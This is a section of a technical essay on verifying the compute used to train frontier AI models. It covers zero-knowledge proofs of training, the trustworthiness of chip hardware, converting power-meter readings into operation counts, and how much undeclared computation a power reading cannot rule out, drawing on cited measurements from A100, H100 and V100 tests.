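### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

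A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Using one for AI training once looked too expensive to be practical. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that verification could add only about 2% to 10% to the developer's costs. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting parameters and its data. During training, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the messages between machines. The inspector picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that the declared calculation leads to the published hashes. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random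 has about a 10^−20 chance of missing every error.

The scheme can enforce a compute limit directly. The developer commits in advance to a maximum number of operations, and the proof for each step adds that step's operations to a running total. If the total exceeds the maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof. The scheme counts each step's operations from the private description of the model. This is close to how developers count compute themselves, and it avoids much of the mismatch between model and hardware operations.

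Most of the overhead comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the results are exactly repeatable. This slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The total overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is a projection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters. If such a proof is infeasible, they would have to redesign the scheme. For now, the scheme covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, and excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

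### Can anyone trust the hardware?

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined operator. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to skimp on it. The operator has the chip in its own building, and the inspector may not trust the company that designed or made it. Flaws in finished hardware are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

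Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited access can defeat the protections on any one chip. But most such attacks leave physical damage, and a large run uses thousands of chips, so the inspector needs to find only one that the operator has altered. The sampling formula therefore applies to tampered chips as well as incriminating snapshots. This argument is strong against physical attacks but weaker if the manufacturer has built in a hidden way to switch off the logging, since using it would leave no damage.

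Petrie and colleagues would deal with both threats by making the second processor open to public inspection and having the enclosure erase its secret keys if anyone opens it. Cankaya thinks it's a mistake to look for a chip that two rival governments would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would have each side run the checks on its own computer and release a result only if the two results match. Both sides would then need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy signals from an optical fibre.

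Many of these objections assume that the operator is a state or is backed by one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that weaker protection, based on existing security features, may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Falsifying the logs of thousands of chips for weeks would probably involve many employees, and 高 reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The security problem therefore looks less serious for the EU and Californian thresholds than it would be under a treaty.

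Baker and colleagues propose measuring from outside the chip, with network taps or power sensors. Inspectors could add these devices to existing data centres, and engineers could design them solely for security. This would be less precise than measuring on the chip, because inspectors would have to infer how many operations the chips performed.

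## How accurately can energy use be converted into operations?

A power meter outside the chips measures energy in joules (one joule is one watt for one second), while the developer declares operations. The inspector converts one to the other like this:

operations = (measured energy − idle energy − overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation

Idle energy is what the chips would have used in the same time while running no job. Overhead energy is the extra energy that any job uses, however little arithmetic it does. The inspector finds the energy per operation by calibration, which means running jobs of known size on the same kind of chip and measuring the energy they use.

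Suppose a chip averages 300 watts for an hour, using 1.08 million joules. Subtracting 80 watts of idle power and 20 watts of overhead leaves 200 watts, or 720,000 joules over the hour. At 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, that comes to 6 × 10^17 operations.

The subtraction magnifies meter errors. If a meter reads 5% high, it shows 315 watts instead of 300. That leaves 215 watts for arithmetic instead of 200, so the estimate is 7.5% too high. Idle power also varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100, the chip that preceded the H100, at 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after heavy work. Using either figure in place of the 80 watts shifts the estimate by about 8%.

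The calibration also has to treat idle power consistently. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy use rose as they fitted more multiplications into a fixed ten-second window. Each extra 16-bit operation used 0.77 picojoules in the most efficient case. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations gave 1.16 picojoules, because the total includes idle energy. An inspector who subtracted the idle energy and then divided by 1.16 would correct for it twice and underestimate the number of operations by a third.

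### Tests on known workloads

In 2026, a researcher tested the conversion on two linked V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that are several generations old. A test program trained small language models on random tokens in 91 configurations, which differed in model size and shape, text length and batch size (how many texts the chip processes at once). The researcher dropped three configurations that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time and ran the other 88 ten times each. Software counted the true number of operations by reading the dimensions of every multiplication.

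The estimator used three signals: the power reported by the chips' own sensors, the share of time that the memory was active, and the amount of data passing between the two chips. It subtracted a fixed amount of energy for each terabyte moved, and the idle and overhead energy. The researcher picked two-thirds of the configurations at random, fitted the constants to those, estimated the operations in the remaining third, and repeated this 200 times.

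| Estimator | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula, all three signals | 15.1% |
| Linear formula, power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Linear formula, power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, all three signals | 10.4% |

The median means that half of the estimates were closer to the truth than this and half were further away, in either direction.

Adding more information made the linear formula worse. The memory signal appears to be the cause, because dropping the data traffic between the chips changed nothing. The signal was crude. It recorded how often the memory was active, and the researcher converted this into terabytes by assuming that the memory always ran at full speed. Memory traffic and arithmetic also tend to grow together, because larger models need more of both, so the calibration runs give little basis for dividing the energy between them. A division that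 fits two-thirds of the configurations can be wrong for the rest.

The neural network did better when given the same signals plus the running time and the ratios between signals. The researcher didn't test a neural network on power alone, so the improvement could have come from the extra signals or from letting the relationship be curved.

An earlier study by the same researcher had more promising results. It tested 21 configurations on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. Each of 200 rounds used 14 configurations for calibration and the other 7 for testing. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, with almost no bias on average. The mean is usually higher than the median for errors like these, so the true gap between the two studies is probably wider than the reported difference. The Jetson was an easier case, with one chip and far fewer configurations.

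Even so, 59% of the Jetson rounds included at least one configuration off by more than 10%. Two persistently difficult configurations out of 21 would be enough to produce roughly that figure. On the V100s, the three-signal estimates for many configurations were off by more than 20% even after taking the median over all rounds. These errors seem to come from the configuration rather than the individual reading. A real training run keeps much the same configuration for weeks, so its error would be largely systematic.

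All these figures come from ordinary workloads. Deliberately atypical workloads raised the median error on the V100s to about 25%, and the largest underestimate was 41%.

### Why the energy per operation varies

The energy used per operation depends most on the number format. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements on the A100, which include idle power, it ranged from 0.8 picojoules in 8-bit integer format to 19.5 in 32-bit format. Within 16-bit format alone, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules.

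Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, studied the reverse conversion. They ran almost 3,000 training jobs on six types of GPU and tried to predict each GPU's power from its model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Power rose roughly linearly with utilisation on every type. Fitting one line per GPU type gave an average error of about 10%, and fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size cut that to about 1%.

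An inspector has to use the line in reverse, to estimate utilisation from power, and this makes the percentage error larger. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts, and at the largest batch size the chip averaged 307 watts and 28% utilisation. With a single line, the average error in power for the A100 was 11%. At 307 watts, that is 34 watts, or 7.5 points of utilisation, so the inspector's count of operations would be off by about 27%. With a 1% error in power, the count would be off by only 2.4%.

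An inspector can get the better figure only by knowing the number format and batch size, both of which the developer chooses. That figure also somewhat overstates the accuracy, because Enskat and Wiesner fitted and tested their lines on the same data, whereas the V100 test used separate configurations.

The straight line does not fit at a batch size of one, where the A100 ran at 0.4% utilisation but still drew 189 watts. It used 62% as much power as at the largest batch size to do about a seventieth of the arithmetic, because it spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. Enskat and Wiesner expect the same problem when a model answers users' questions, since producing text one token at a time is also limited by memory. An inspector who applied a training calibration to such work would greatly overestimate the number of operations.

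Energy use per operation also varies for whole servers. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s. Both runs went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same number of operations. With a batch size of 512 images, training took 27 hours and used 123 kWh. With 4,096 images, it took 5 hours and used 30 kWh.

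Idle energy explains little of this difference. The idle server drew 1.86 kW, which accounts for about 50 kWh of the longer run and 10 kWh of the shorter one. Subtracting that leaves 73 and 20 kWh, so the energy per operation still differs by a factor of 3.6. This is an extreme case, because the images were tiny and the first run kept the chips only 36% busy. A developer paying for thousands of chips would avoid such waste. But neither run involved cheating, and an inspector who assumed the same energy per operation for every H100 server would have badly misjudged one of them.

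### From two chips to a large cluster

The V100 test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a run near a legal threshold. Each V100 held a complete copy of a small model and had only one partner to wait for. In a large run, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and every step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes. One faulty chip can leave all the others drawing power while they wait. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites slowdowns of tens of per cent that lasted from tens of seconds to hours. Enskat and Wiesner used one chip at a time, and they note that applying their results to a cluster would require modelling the communication and waiting separately.

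The workloads were also artificial, because the models were trained on random tokens. A model can't learn anything from these, so the numbers inside it may differ from those in a real run, and the energy used by a multiplication depends partly on the numbers being multiplied. All of the V100 runs used 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit. The researcher also calibrated and tested the estimator on the same two chips, whereas an inspector would have to calibrate it on a few sample chips and apply the result to thousands of others.

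The software that supplied the true totals counts model operations, which exclude repeated work. An estimator calibrated on runs without repeated work would therefore overestimate the total by up to a third if a developer repeated the whole forward pass.

### How good are the chips' own sensors?

The V100 test relied on the power sensors built into Nvidia's chips. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked these sensors on more than 70 GPUs, about 20 of which they could also connect to an external meter. Nvidia specified an accuracy of within 5 watts, but they found that the error was proportional to the power, usually within 5% either way. For an H100 running at its rated 700 watts, that means an error of up to 35 watts.

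The sensors also measure power only part of the time. On the V100, each reading is an average over 10 milliseconds of every 20. On the A100 and H100, it covers 25 milliseconds of every 100, so the sensor misses three-quarters of the running time. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) still lists this as a cause of under-reported energy on recent Nvidia chips. The V100 researcher took only two readings a second, which would have covered about 2% of each run.

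The sensor's timing matters a great deal for short jobs. When Yang and colleagues ran an A100 under a load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, in step with the sensor, the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They brought this below 5% by pausing the load for 25 milliseconds at intervals, so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle. A training run lasting weeks is unlikely to stay in step with the sensor, so most of this error should average out.

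Each sensor reads consistently high or low, so the 5% error doesn't average out on any one chip, but it might largely average out across a cluster. Yang and colleagues saw no pattern in the errors by model or manufacturer, and if the errors are independent, their average over 10,000 chips would be close to zero, though they warn that this isn't guaranteed.

Newer chips also have a counter that adds up energy directly, which Kimpson and colleagues used for their A100 measurements. They found no published accuracy for it, so they assumed 5%, a figure Nvidia gave for the power readings of much older chips.

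For an honest operator with thousands of chips, the sensors are probably not the main source of error. But the operator controls the sensors, so a dishonest one could falsify the readings.

An inspector's own instrument avoids that problem, but it has to be one that can measure energy use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, a later version of the H100. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from other uses of the chip with 97% accuracy. However, their probe responds only to changes in current faster than 34 times a second. It can't detect a steady current, so it can't measure how much energy the chip uses.

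### Chip, server or building?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect inspectors' meters, in practice, to be installed at the power input to a server rack or a whole building and to take about ten readings a second. That is fast enough to total the energy used, but the farther a meter is from the chip, the more equipment it covers that does none of the arithmetic being counted.

| Position of meter | What it adds to the chips | Main difficulty |
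|---|---|---|
| Each chip's power cable | Nothing beyond the chip's own circuit board | Thousands of meters to install and protect |
| Server or rack | Processors, main memory, fans, losses in power supplies | The extra equipment doesn't always use a fixed share |
| Building | Cooling, lighting, other servers | Cooling varies, and other jobs share the meter |

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate these uses even in a single modern server. The server's sensors reported the total and the shares of the chips, processors and memory. Everything else, including fans, storage and losses in the voltage regulators and power supplies, was combined into one remainder.

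Evidence is mixed on whether the rest of a machine adds a steady amount to its chips' energy use. Enskat and Wiesner compared chip readings with an external meter for two types of GPU and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with the rest of the machine adding a constant amount. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted a whole server's consumption from the chips' reported energy, with average errors of 28% to 44% depending on the model. Those servers were answering queries on several chips at once, whereas Enskat and Wiesner kept a single chip under a steady load. Training is a steadier load than answering queries, so it may be closer to Enskat and Wiesner's result, but large training runs also use many chips.

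### Working back from the building's meter

Epoch AI estimates the peak power of a data centre from its chips. In Epoch AI's formula,

building power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The 1.82 covers the rest of the server. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power used by the whole building divided by the power used by its computing equipment, so it accounts mainly for cooling. Epoch AI puts the 2023 average for specialised AI data centres at 1.14.

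For 10,000 H100s, the chips need 7 MW, the servers 12.7 MW and the building 14.5 MW. An inspector with a meter on the building starts from the 14.5 MW and divides. The result depends heavily on which published factors the inspector chooses:

| Server factor | PUE | Implied chip power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 1.14 | 7.0 MW |
| 1.82 | 1.09 | 7.3 MW |
| 1.82 | 1.40 | 5.7 MW |
| 2.03 | 1.14 | 6.3 MW |
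| 1.50 | 1.14 | 8.5 MW |
| 1.50 | 1.09 | 8.9 MW |
| 2.03 | 1.40 | 5.1 MW |

All of these factors are plausible. The 1.82 matches the server's 10.2 kW rating divided by the 5.6 kW rating of its eight chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the same method in more detail, cited the same server specifications but used 2.03. Latif and colleagues never saw their server draw more than about 8.5 kW, even in a stress test. If its chips were using their full 5.6 kW at that point, the true factor was about 1.5. For cooling, Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 1.4 at peak for data centres outside the largest cloud companies. Peak values tend to be a little higher than averages because hot days need more cooling, so an inspector adding up energy over a whole run should use an average.

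The factors also vary with the hardware. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment such as network switches, and 1.4 for peak PUE. Multiplied together, these give 2.44, compared with 2.07 for the H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* applies one server factor to every type of chip, which it describes as a key limitation of its method.

Any error in chip power then grows when the inspector subtracts idle and overhead energy. If these make up a third of the chips' consumption, as in the first example, an estimate of 8.5 MW instead of 7 MW raises the number of operations by 32%, not 21%. Suppose the inspector knows the server factor with a standard deviation of 10%, the PUE with 5% and the energy per operation with 10%. The subtraction increases the first two to 15% and 7.5%. If the three errors are independent, the estimate has a standard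 deviation of

√(15² + 7.5² + 10²) ≈ 20%

All three errors could be largely systematic.

Rated power cannot replace metered energy use. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their maximum power on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

The inspector can avoid most of the conversion chain by calibrating where the meter sits. If the operator runs a test job of known size on the actual servers, the reading at the rack already includes the fans, processors and power-supply losses, so the inspector doesn't need a specification sheet to remove them. The test job would have to resemble the declared run in number format, batch size and communication between chips. Calibrating at the rack also excludes the building's cooling, which varies with the weather and would make a calibration at the building's input go out of date.

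## How much undeclared computing can a power reading fail to exclude?

Calibrating at the rack works as long as the operator later runs its chips the way it ran the test job. A dishonest operator can change how much energy each operation takes after the calibration, so the typical errors found on ordinary workloads are a poor guide to how much computation it could hide. The inspector needs to know the most undeclared computation the same chips could have done without pushing the meter reading above what an honest operator might have used for the declared work.

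Kimpson and colleagues give the main quantitative answer so far. They measure the hidden fraction, β (beta), the largest undeclared computation that a power reading can't exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. They put β at 1.16 for the A100. A value above 1 means a power reading can't rule out more undeclared work than the chip could do in the whole period at its peak rate in the declared format. Extra conditions bring β down to 0.059, but they require the inspector to know the chip's clock speed and to make an assumption about the undeclared work that nobody can check. There is also no practical way to observe the clock speed without trusting the operator.

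The undeclared work could be a second job sharing the chips with a declared run, or part of the declared run that the developer left out of its reported compute. Both add to the same energy total.

### One energy total fits many workloads

A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch on and off. Kimpson and colleagues treat the energy per operation as the product of the four factors named earlier. The operator controls these factors, and a power meter doesn't measure them.

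| Factor | Largest effect on an A100's energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 times | Measured |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 times | Measured on large matrix multiplications |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times | Assumed from typical chip voltages |

The three measured effects multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold range across all the measurements. Clock speed isn't a separate factor because it changes the energy per operation only by requiring a higher voltage. A faster clock raises the power, but it also finishes the work sooner.

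The effect of the data values on power draw is probably the least familiar. If a circuit multiplies the same numbers repeatedly, few of its bits change, so few transistors switch. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100. The chip drew about 239 watts when each matrix held a single repeated value and about 398 watts when the numbers were random. It also ran slightly slower on the random numbers, so each operation took about 74% more energy.

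This also happens on GPUs other than the A100. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also changed the data while keeping the size of the multiplication fixed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the power changed by almost 40%, and they repeated some of the tests on an H100, a V100 and an RTX 6000. The running time hardly changed in their main tests, so timing the job would not have revealed the difference.

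Memory matters little in the table because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. It matters more in work that reuses numbers less. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured text generation on an H200 and found that the energy per token fell more than 20-fold when the chip handled 32 texts at once instead of one. Each token needs about the same useful arithmetic in both cases, but a chip pads very small batches with wasted operations, so the difference per operation executed is smaller. The energy used by a large multiplication can also vary somewhat. On a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, found that moving data accounted for 17.9% of the energy of one such multiplication. They cut this share to 12.6% by rewriting the program, without changing the arithmetic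 or the answer.

Kimpson and colleagues had to assume the effect of voltage because the computing centre they used didn't let them set the clock. Other measurements suggest the assumption is reasonable. Liu and colleagues found that voltage rises steeply as a chip approaches its top speed. Their model, in which the energy of each event inside the chip grows with the square of the voltage, fits the B200 well. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) used the same model of A100 and could set its clock. Training Llama 3 at 1,170 MHz instead of the maximum 1,410 MHz took 22% less energy and 18% more time. Since the slower run also spent more time drawing idle power, the energy of the arithmetic probably fell by more than 22%. For text generation, where the chip mostly waits for memory, Ma and colleagues saved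 20% to 32% of the energy by lowering the clock, with almost no loss of speed.

Suppose a meter records a million joules from an A100 working in 16-bit format. At 2.19 picojoules per operation, including idle power, that is 4.6 × 10^17 operations, and at 1.10 picojoules it is 9.1 × 10^17. Both energy figures lie within the range that Kimpson and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic. If the inspector doesn't know the number format either, the number of operations could be anywhere from 5 × 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^18.

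Predicting energy from a known workload is much easier than inferring the workload from energy, because many different workloads can use the same total energy. *TokenJoule* (2026) predicted the energy of training runs with an average error of 4.4% on single A100s and 3.0% on groups of two to eight. The model by Liu and colleagues was off by only 0.69% on the B200, but it needs counts of activity inside the chip, such as the number of bytes read from each level of memory, which an inspector outside the chip doesn't have. With one fixed figure for the energy per operation, the average error was 5.9% and the largest was 25%, even though these were ordinary jobs that nobody had designed to mislead.

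### Two limits on undeclared work

Every operation uses energy, so energy still limits how much computing an operator could hide. The chip's speed also limits it. Kimpson and colleagues derive β by calculating both limits and taking the smaller.

The energy limit starts from the alarm rule. The inspector works out the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used, and raises an alarm only if the meter shows more:

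alarm if measured energy > r_hi × C + E_hi

C is the declared number of operations, r_hi is the highest plausible energy per declared operation, and E_hi is the highest plausible overhead, which here includes idle power. The declared work may in fact have used much less. At the bottom of both ranges it would have used r_lo × C + E_lo. The difference is energy that undeclared work could use without triggering the alarm. If each undeclared operation adds at least r_u, then

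undeclared operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C + (E_hi − E_lo)] ÷ r_u

Dividing by the chip's capacity turns this into a fraction. Let h be the declared work as a share of capacity, F the chip's peak rate in the declared format, and ΔP the width of the overhead range in watts. The energy limit becomes

sh + b, where s = (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_u and b = ΔP ÷ (r_u × F)

So s measures how uncertain the energy of the declared work is, compared with the energy an undeclared operation uses, and b does the same for the overhead.

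The capacity limit is simpler. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the undeclared work uses a format in which the chip is γ (gamma) times as fast, the free time is worth (1 − h)γ. The undeclared work has to satisfy both limits:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it needed. The capacity limit falls, because more declared work leaves less free time. β is therefore largest where the two are equal. Setting sh + b = (1 − h)γ gives h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), and putting that back into either limit gives the worst case:

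β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

This holds if b is smaller than γ, as it is for the A100.

### Measuring the ranges on an A100

For the energy of declared work, Kimpson and colleagues use the 16-bit range from the example above, 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. They leave out the other formats because they assume that a separate check, such as re-execution or a zero-knowledge proof, has confirmed that the declared work ran and that it used the format the operator stated, neither of which a power meter can confirm.

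They based the overhead range on the idle readings mentioned earlier, which ran from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the chip's sensor in either direction widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts.

The third quantity is the least energy that an undeclared operation could add. It comes from the ten-second tests described earlier, in which each extra 16-bit operation added 0.77 picojoules and each extra 8-bit operation added 0.53. The extra multiplications in those tests used only zeros, which take the least energy. As a precaution, the calculation uses the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.76 and 0.51.

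The A100's published peaks are 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit. With 16-bit declared work and 8-bit undeclared work,

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second on average. This work and the overhead would draw 388 watts at the top of both ranges and 204 watts at the bottom. The 184-watt difference could power about 361 trillion undeclared 8-bit operations per second, which is 1.16 times the 16-bit peak.

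β is smaller at other levels of utilisation:

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A utilisation of 42% is ordinary for a large training run. Above it, the capacity limit on undeclared computing is lower than the power limit, so the power meter adds nothing to what the inspector could work out from the chip's peak speed and the declaration. Below it, the power reading lowers the limit, but not by much for a run at 30% or 40%. β is a share of capacity, not of the declared run, so at 42% utilisation a β of 1.16 is about 2.8 times the declared work.

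The bound of 1.16 is built from worst values, so it may be more than a real job could reach. A constructed test showed that the worst case is at least 0.41, so the true worst case for these chips lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Published peak speeds are also higher than the chip reaches in practice. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 308 trillion in 8-bit, β would be 0.91.

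The figure would be 0.66 if the undeclared work had to use 16-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for someone secretly training a frontier model on A100s, because the chip's 8-bit format handles only integers, which they don't consider workable for such training. I would not extend this assumption to newer chips, which have an 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used for most of the operations in training V3.

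### Why watching for longer does not help

None of this uncertainty comes from the meter, which Kimpson and colleagues assume has no random error. A meter with a random error of 1%, taking ten readings a second, would give the average power over a day to about 0.001% if the errors were independent, and β would still be 1.16. Measuring for two days instead of one would not help either, because the declared work, the uncertainty about its energy and the chip's spare capacity would all double, so their ratios would stay the same.

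A more accurate sensor would barely help either. The 5% allowance for sensor error accounts for only 7.9 of the 41.2 watts in the overhead range, and removing the allowance would lower β from 1.16 to 1.13.

Uncertainty about the energy per operation resembles a systematic error, but it is harder to correct. If a scale always reads 0.2 kg too heavy, an inspector can measure the error with a reference weight and subtract it. But an operator can change the energy per operation after the calibration, or from one hour to the next. The inspector can therefore use test jobs to find the range of possible values, but not to determine which of them applied during the run.

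This also means that β, unlike a detection floor, has no false alarm probability. If the ranges are right, an honest operator never triggers the alarm, but an operator running undeclared work up to β might never trigger it either.

A detailed record of how the power rises and falls could exclude more undeclared computing than a single total. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and a declared schedule would restrict them further, but Kimpson and colleagues have not calculated how much these limits would reduce β. Such records are already useful for other questions. Kimpson and colleagues used simulations to study how to tell whether a building is training a model at all, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested on an H200 whether a chip's work matches its declaration.

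### Conditions that lower the hidden fraction

An inspector who knows more than the energy total can narrow the ranges. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What changes in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format checked | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-executed, with the clock and data location observed | Uncertainty about declared work falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
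| Undeclared work resembles measured transformer blocks | Cost of an undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Overhead limited to that of a chip in use | Overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because the inspector can run the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, and measure the energy directly. The remaining source of error is the difference between the inspector's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more A100s and got results within 2% to 3% of the first one's, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. They allow for a slightly larger difference, 0.05 picojoules, and get 0.34. They haven't measured how much different types of chip differ. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

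But re-execution helps very little unless the inspector also knows the original clock speed, because the voltage, and therefore the energy per operation, depends on it. Suppose the declared work takes 2.19 picojoules per operation at a high voltage and two-thirds of that, 1.46, at a low one. The uncertainty is then 0.73 picojoules instead of 0.05, and the formula gives a β of about 0.99, which is almost no better than the inspector would get by checking the work's format.

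An inspector could learn the clock speed in three ways. The chip could report it in a form that the operator can't forge, the data centre could lock the clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these deployable today, so 0.34 and the lower figures describe what an inspector might achieve if one of them became available.

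The next reduction, to 0.071, depends on what the undeclared work is. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless, so a developer that wanted to train a model would have to use more energy per operation. To estimate how much more, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit format and ran it on real text. They tested two configurations with different proportions of 8-bit multiplication and 16-bit attention. Each extra operation used 2.54 picojoules in one and 3.21 in the other, and they again used the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.53.

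That is about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, and it cuts β by nearly the same factor. However, the inspector can't check this condition, because it applies to undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues present the figure as a case study, not as the minimum energy for useful computation. If some useful job used only 1 picojoule per operation, β would be 0.18. Without a clock reading, β would still be about 0.3 even if the inspector accepted the assumption about transformer blocks, and it would be higher if a lower voltage made the undeclared work use less energy per operation too.

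The last condition is easier to accept. The overhead range includes readings from a chip on which no program has started, but a chip that is busy throughout the period can't be in that state. Leaving out those readings narrows the range to 31.3 watts. On its own, this would only lower β from 1.16 to 1.12, since most of the uncertainty at that stage is about the declared work. Once the other conditions have removed most of that uncertainty, about 70% of what remains comes from overhead. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would roughly halve β again, to 0.030.

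### How far the A100 results extend

All of these figures come from one GPU model, released in 2020, with one version of its control software. The formula applies to any chip, but an inspector would have to measure the ranges again for each new one. Evidence from the H100, H200 and B200 makes it likely that data values, memory use and voltage also matter on newer chips, but it doesn't show whether β would be larger or smaller.

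The missing clock measurements also mean that 1.16 may be too low for an operator who can set the clock speed. During the tests of declared work, the chip adjusted its clock speed automatically, always between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. An operator could run it much slower, which would lower the bottom of the declared range and perhaps the energy used per undeclared operation. If both fell by a third, the formula would give a β of about 1.5, although a slower chip would also have less spare capacity than its published peak implies.

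Kimpson and colleagues also read energy use from the chip's own counter, which suited a laboratory test because nobody was trying to falsify the readings. An inspector would use a meter on the power supply, which also measures cooling and conversion losses. Including these would widen the overhead range, which would affect the lowest figures most. Doubling the range in the last row of the table would raise β from 0.059 to about 0.10.

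There is also no version of the formula for a whole data centre. Each chip has its own utilisation and spare capacity, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them, so some chips could be fully occupied while others have most of their time free. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the worst case over every possible division, so an inspector can't yet apply a figure measured on one A100 to a building with thousands of chips.

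## What do chip counts add?

A limit based on chip counts, unlike one based on power, extends easily to a whole data centre. The site's capacity (chips × peak rate × time) is a ceiling that no choice of code or data can raise. The peak rate has to be the one for the fastest number format that the training could use, or a developer could exceed the supposed ceiling by switching formats. For the H100, that is the 8-bit rate of about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, H100s would need at least this long to reach the legal thresholds:

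| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 585 days | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 58 days | 585 days |
| 10,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

Like a cloud bill, the ceiling can rule out a large training run at a small site but not at a large one. A developer that trained for 50 days on 1,000 H100s can't have reached 10^25 FLOP on them. With 10,000 H100s, the ceiling for the same 50 days is 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it can't show whether a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 actually used 2 × 10^25.

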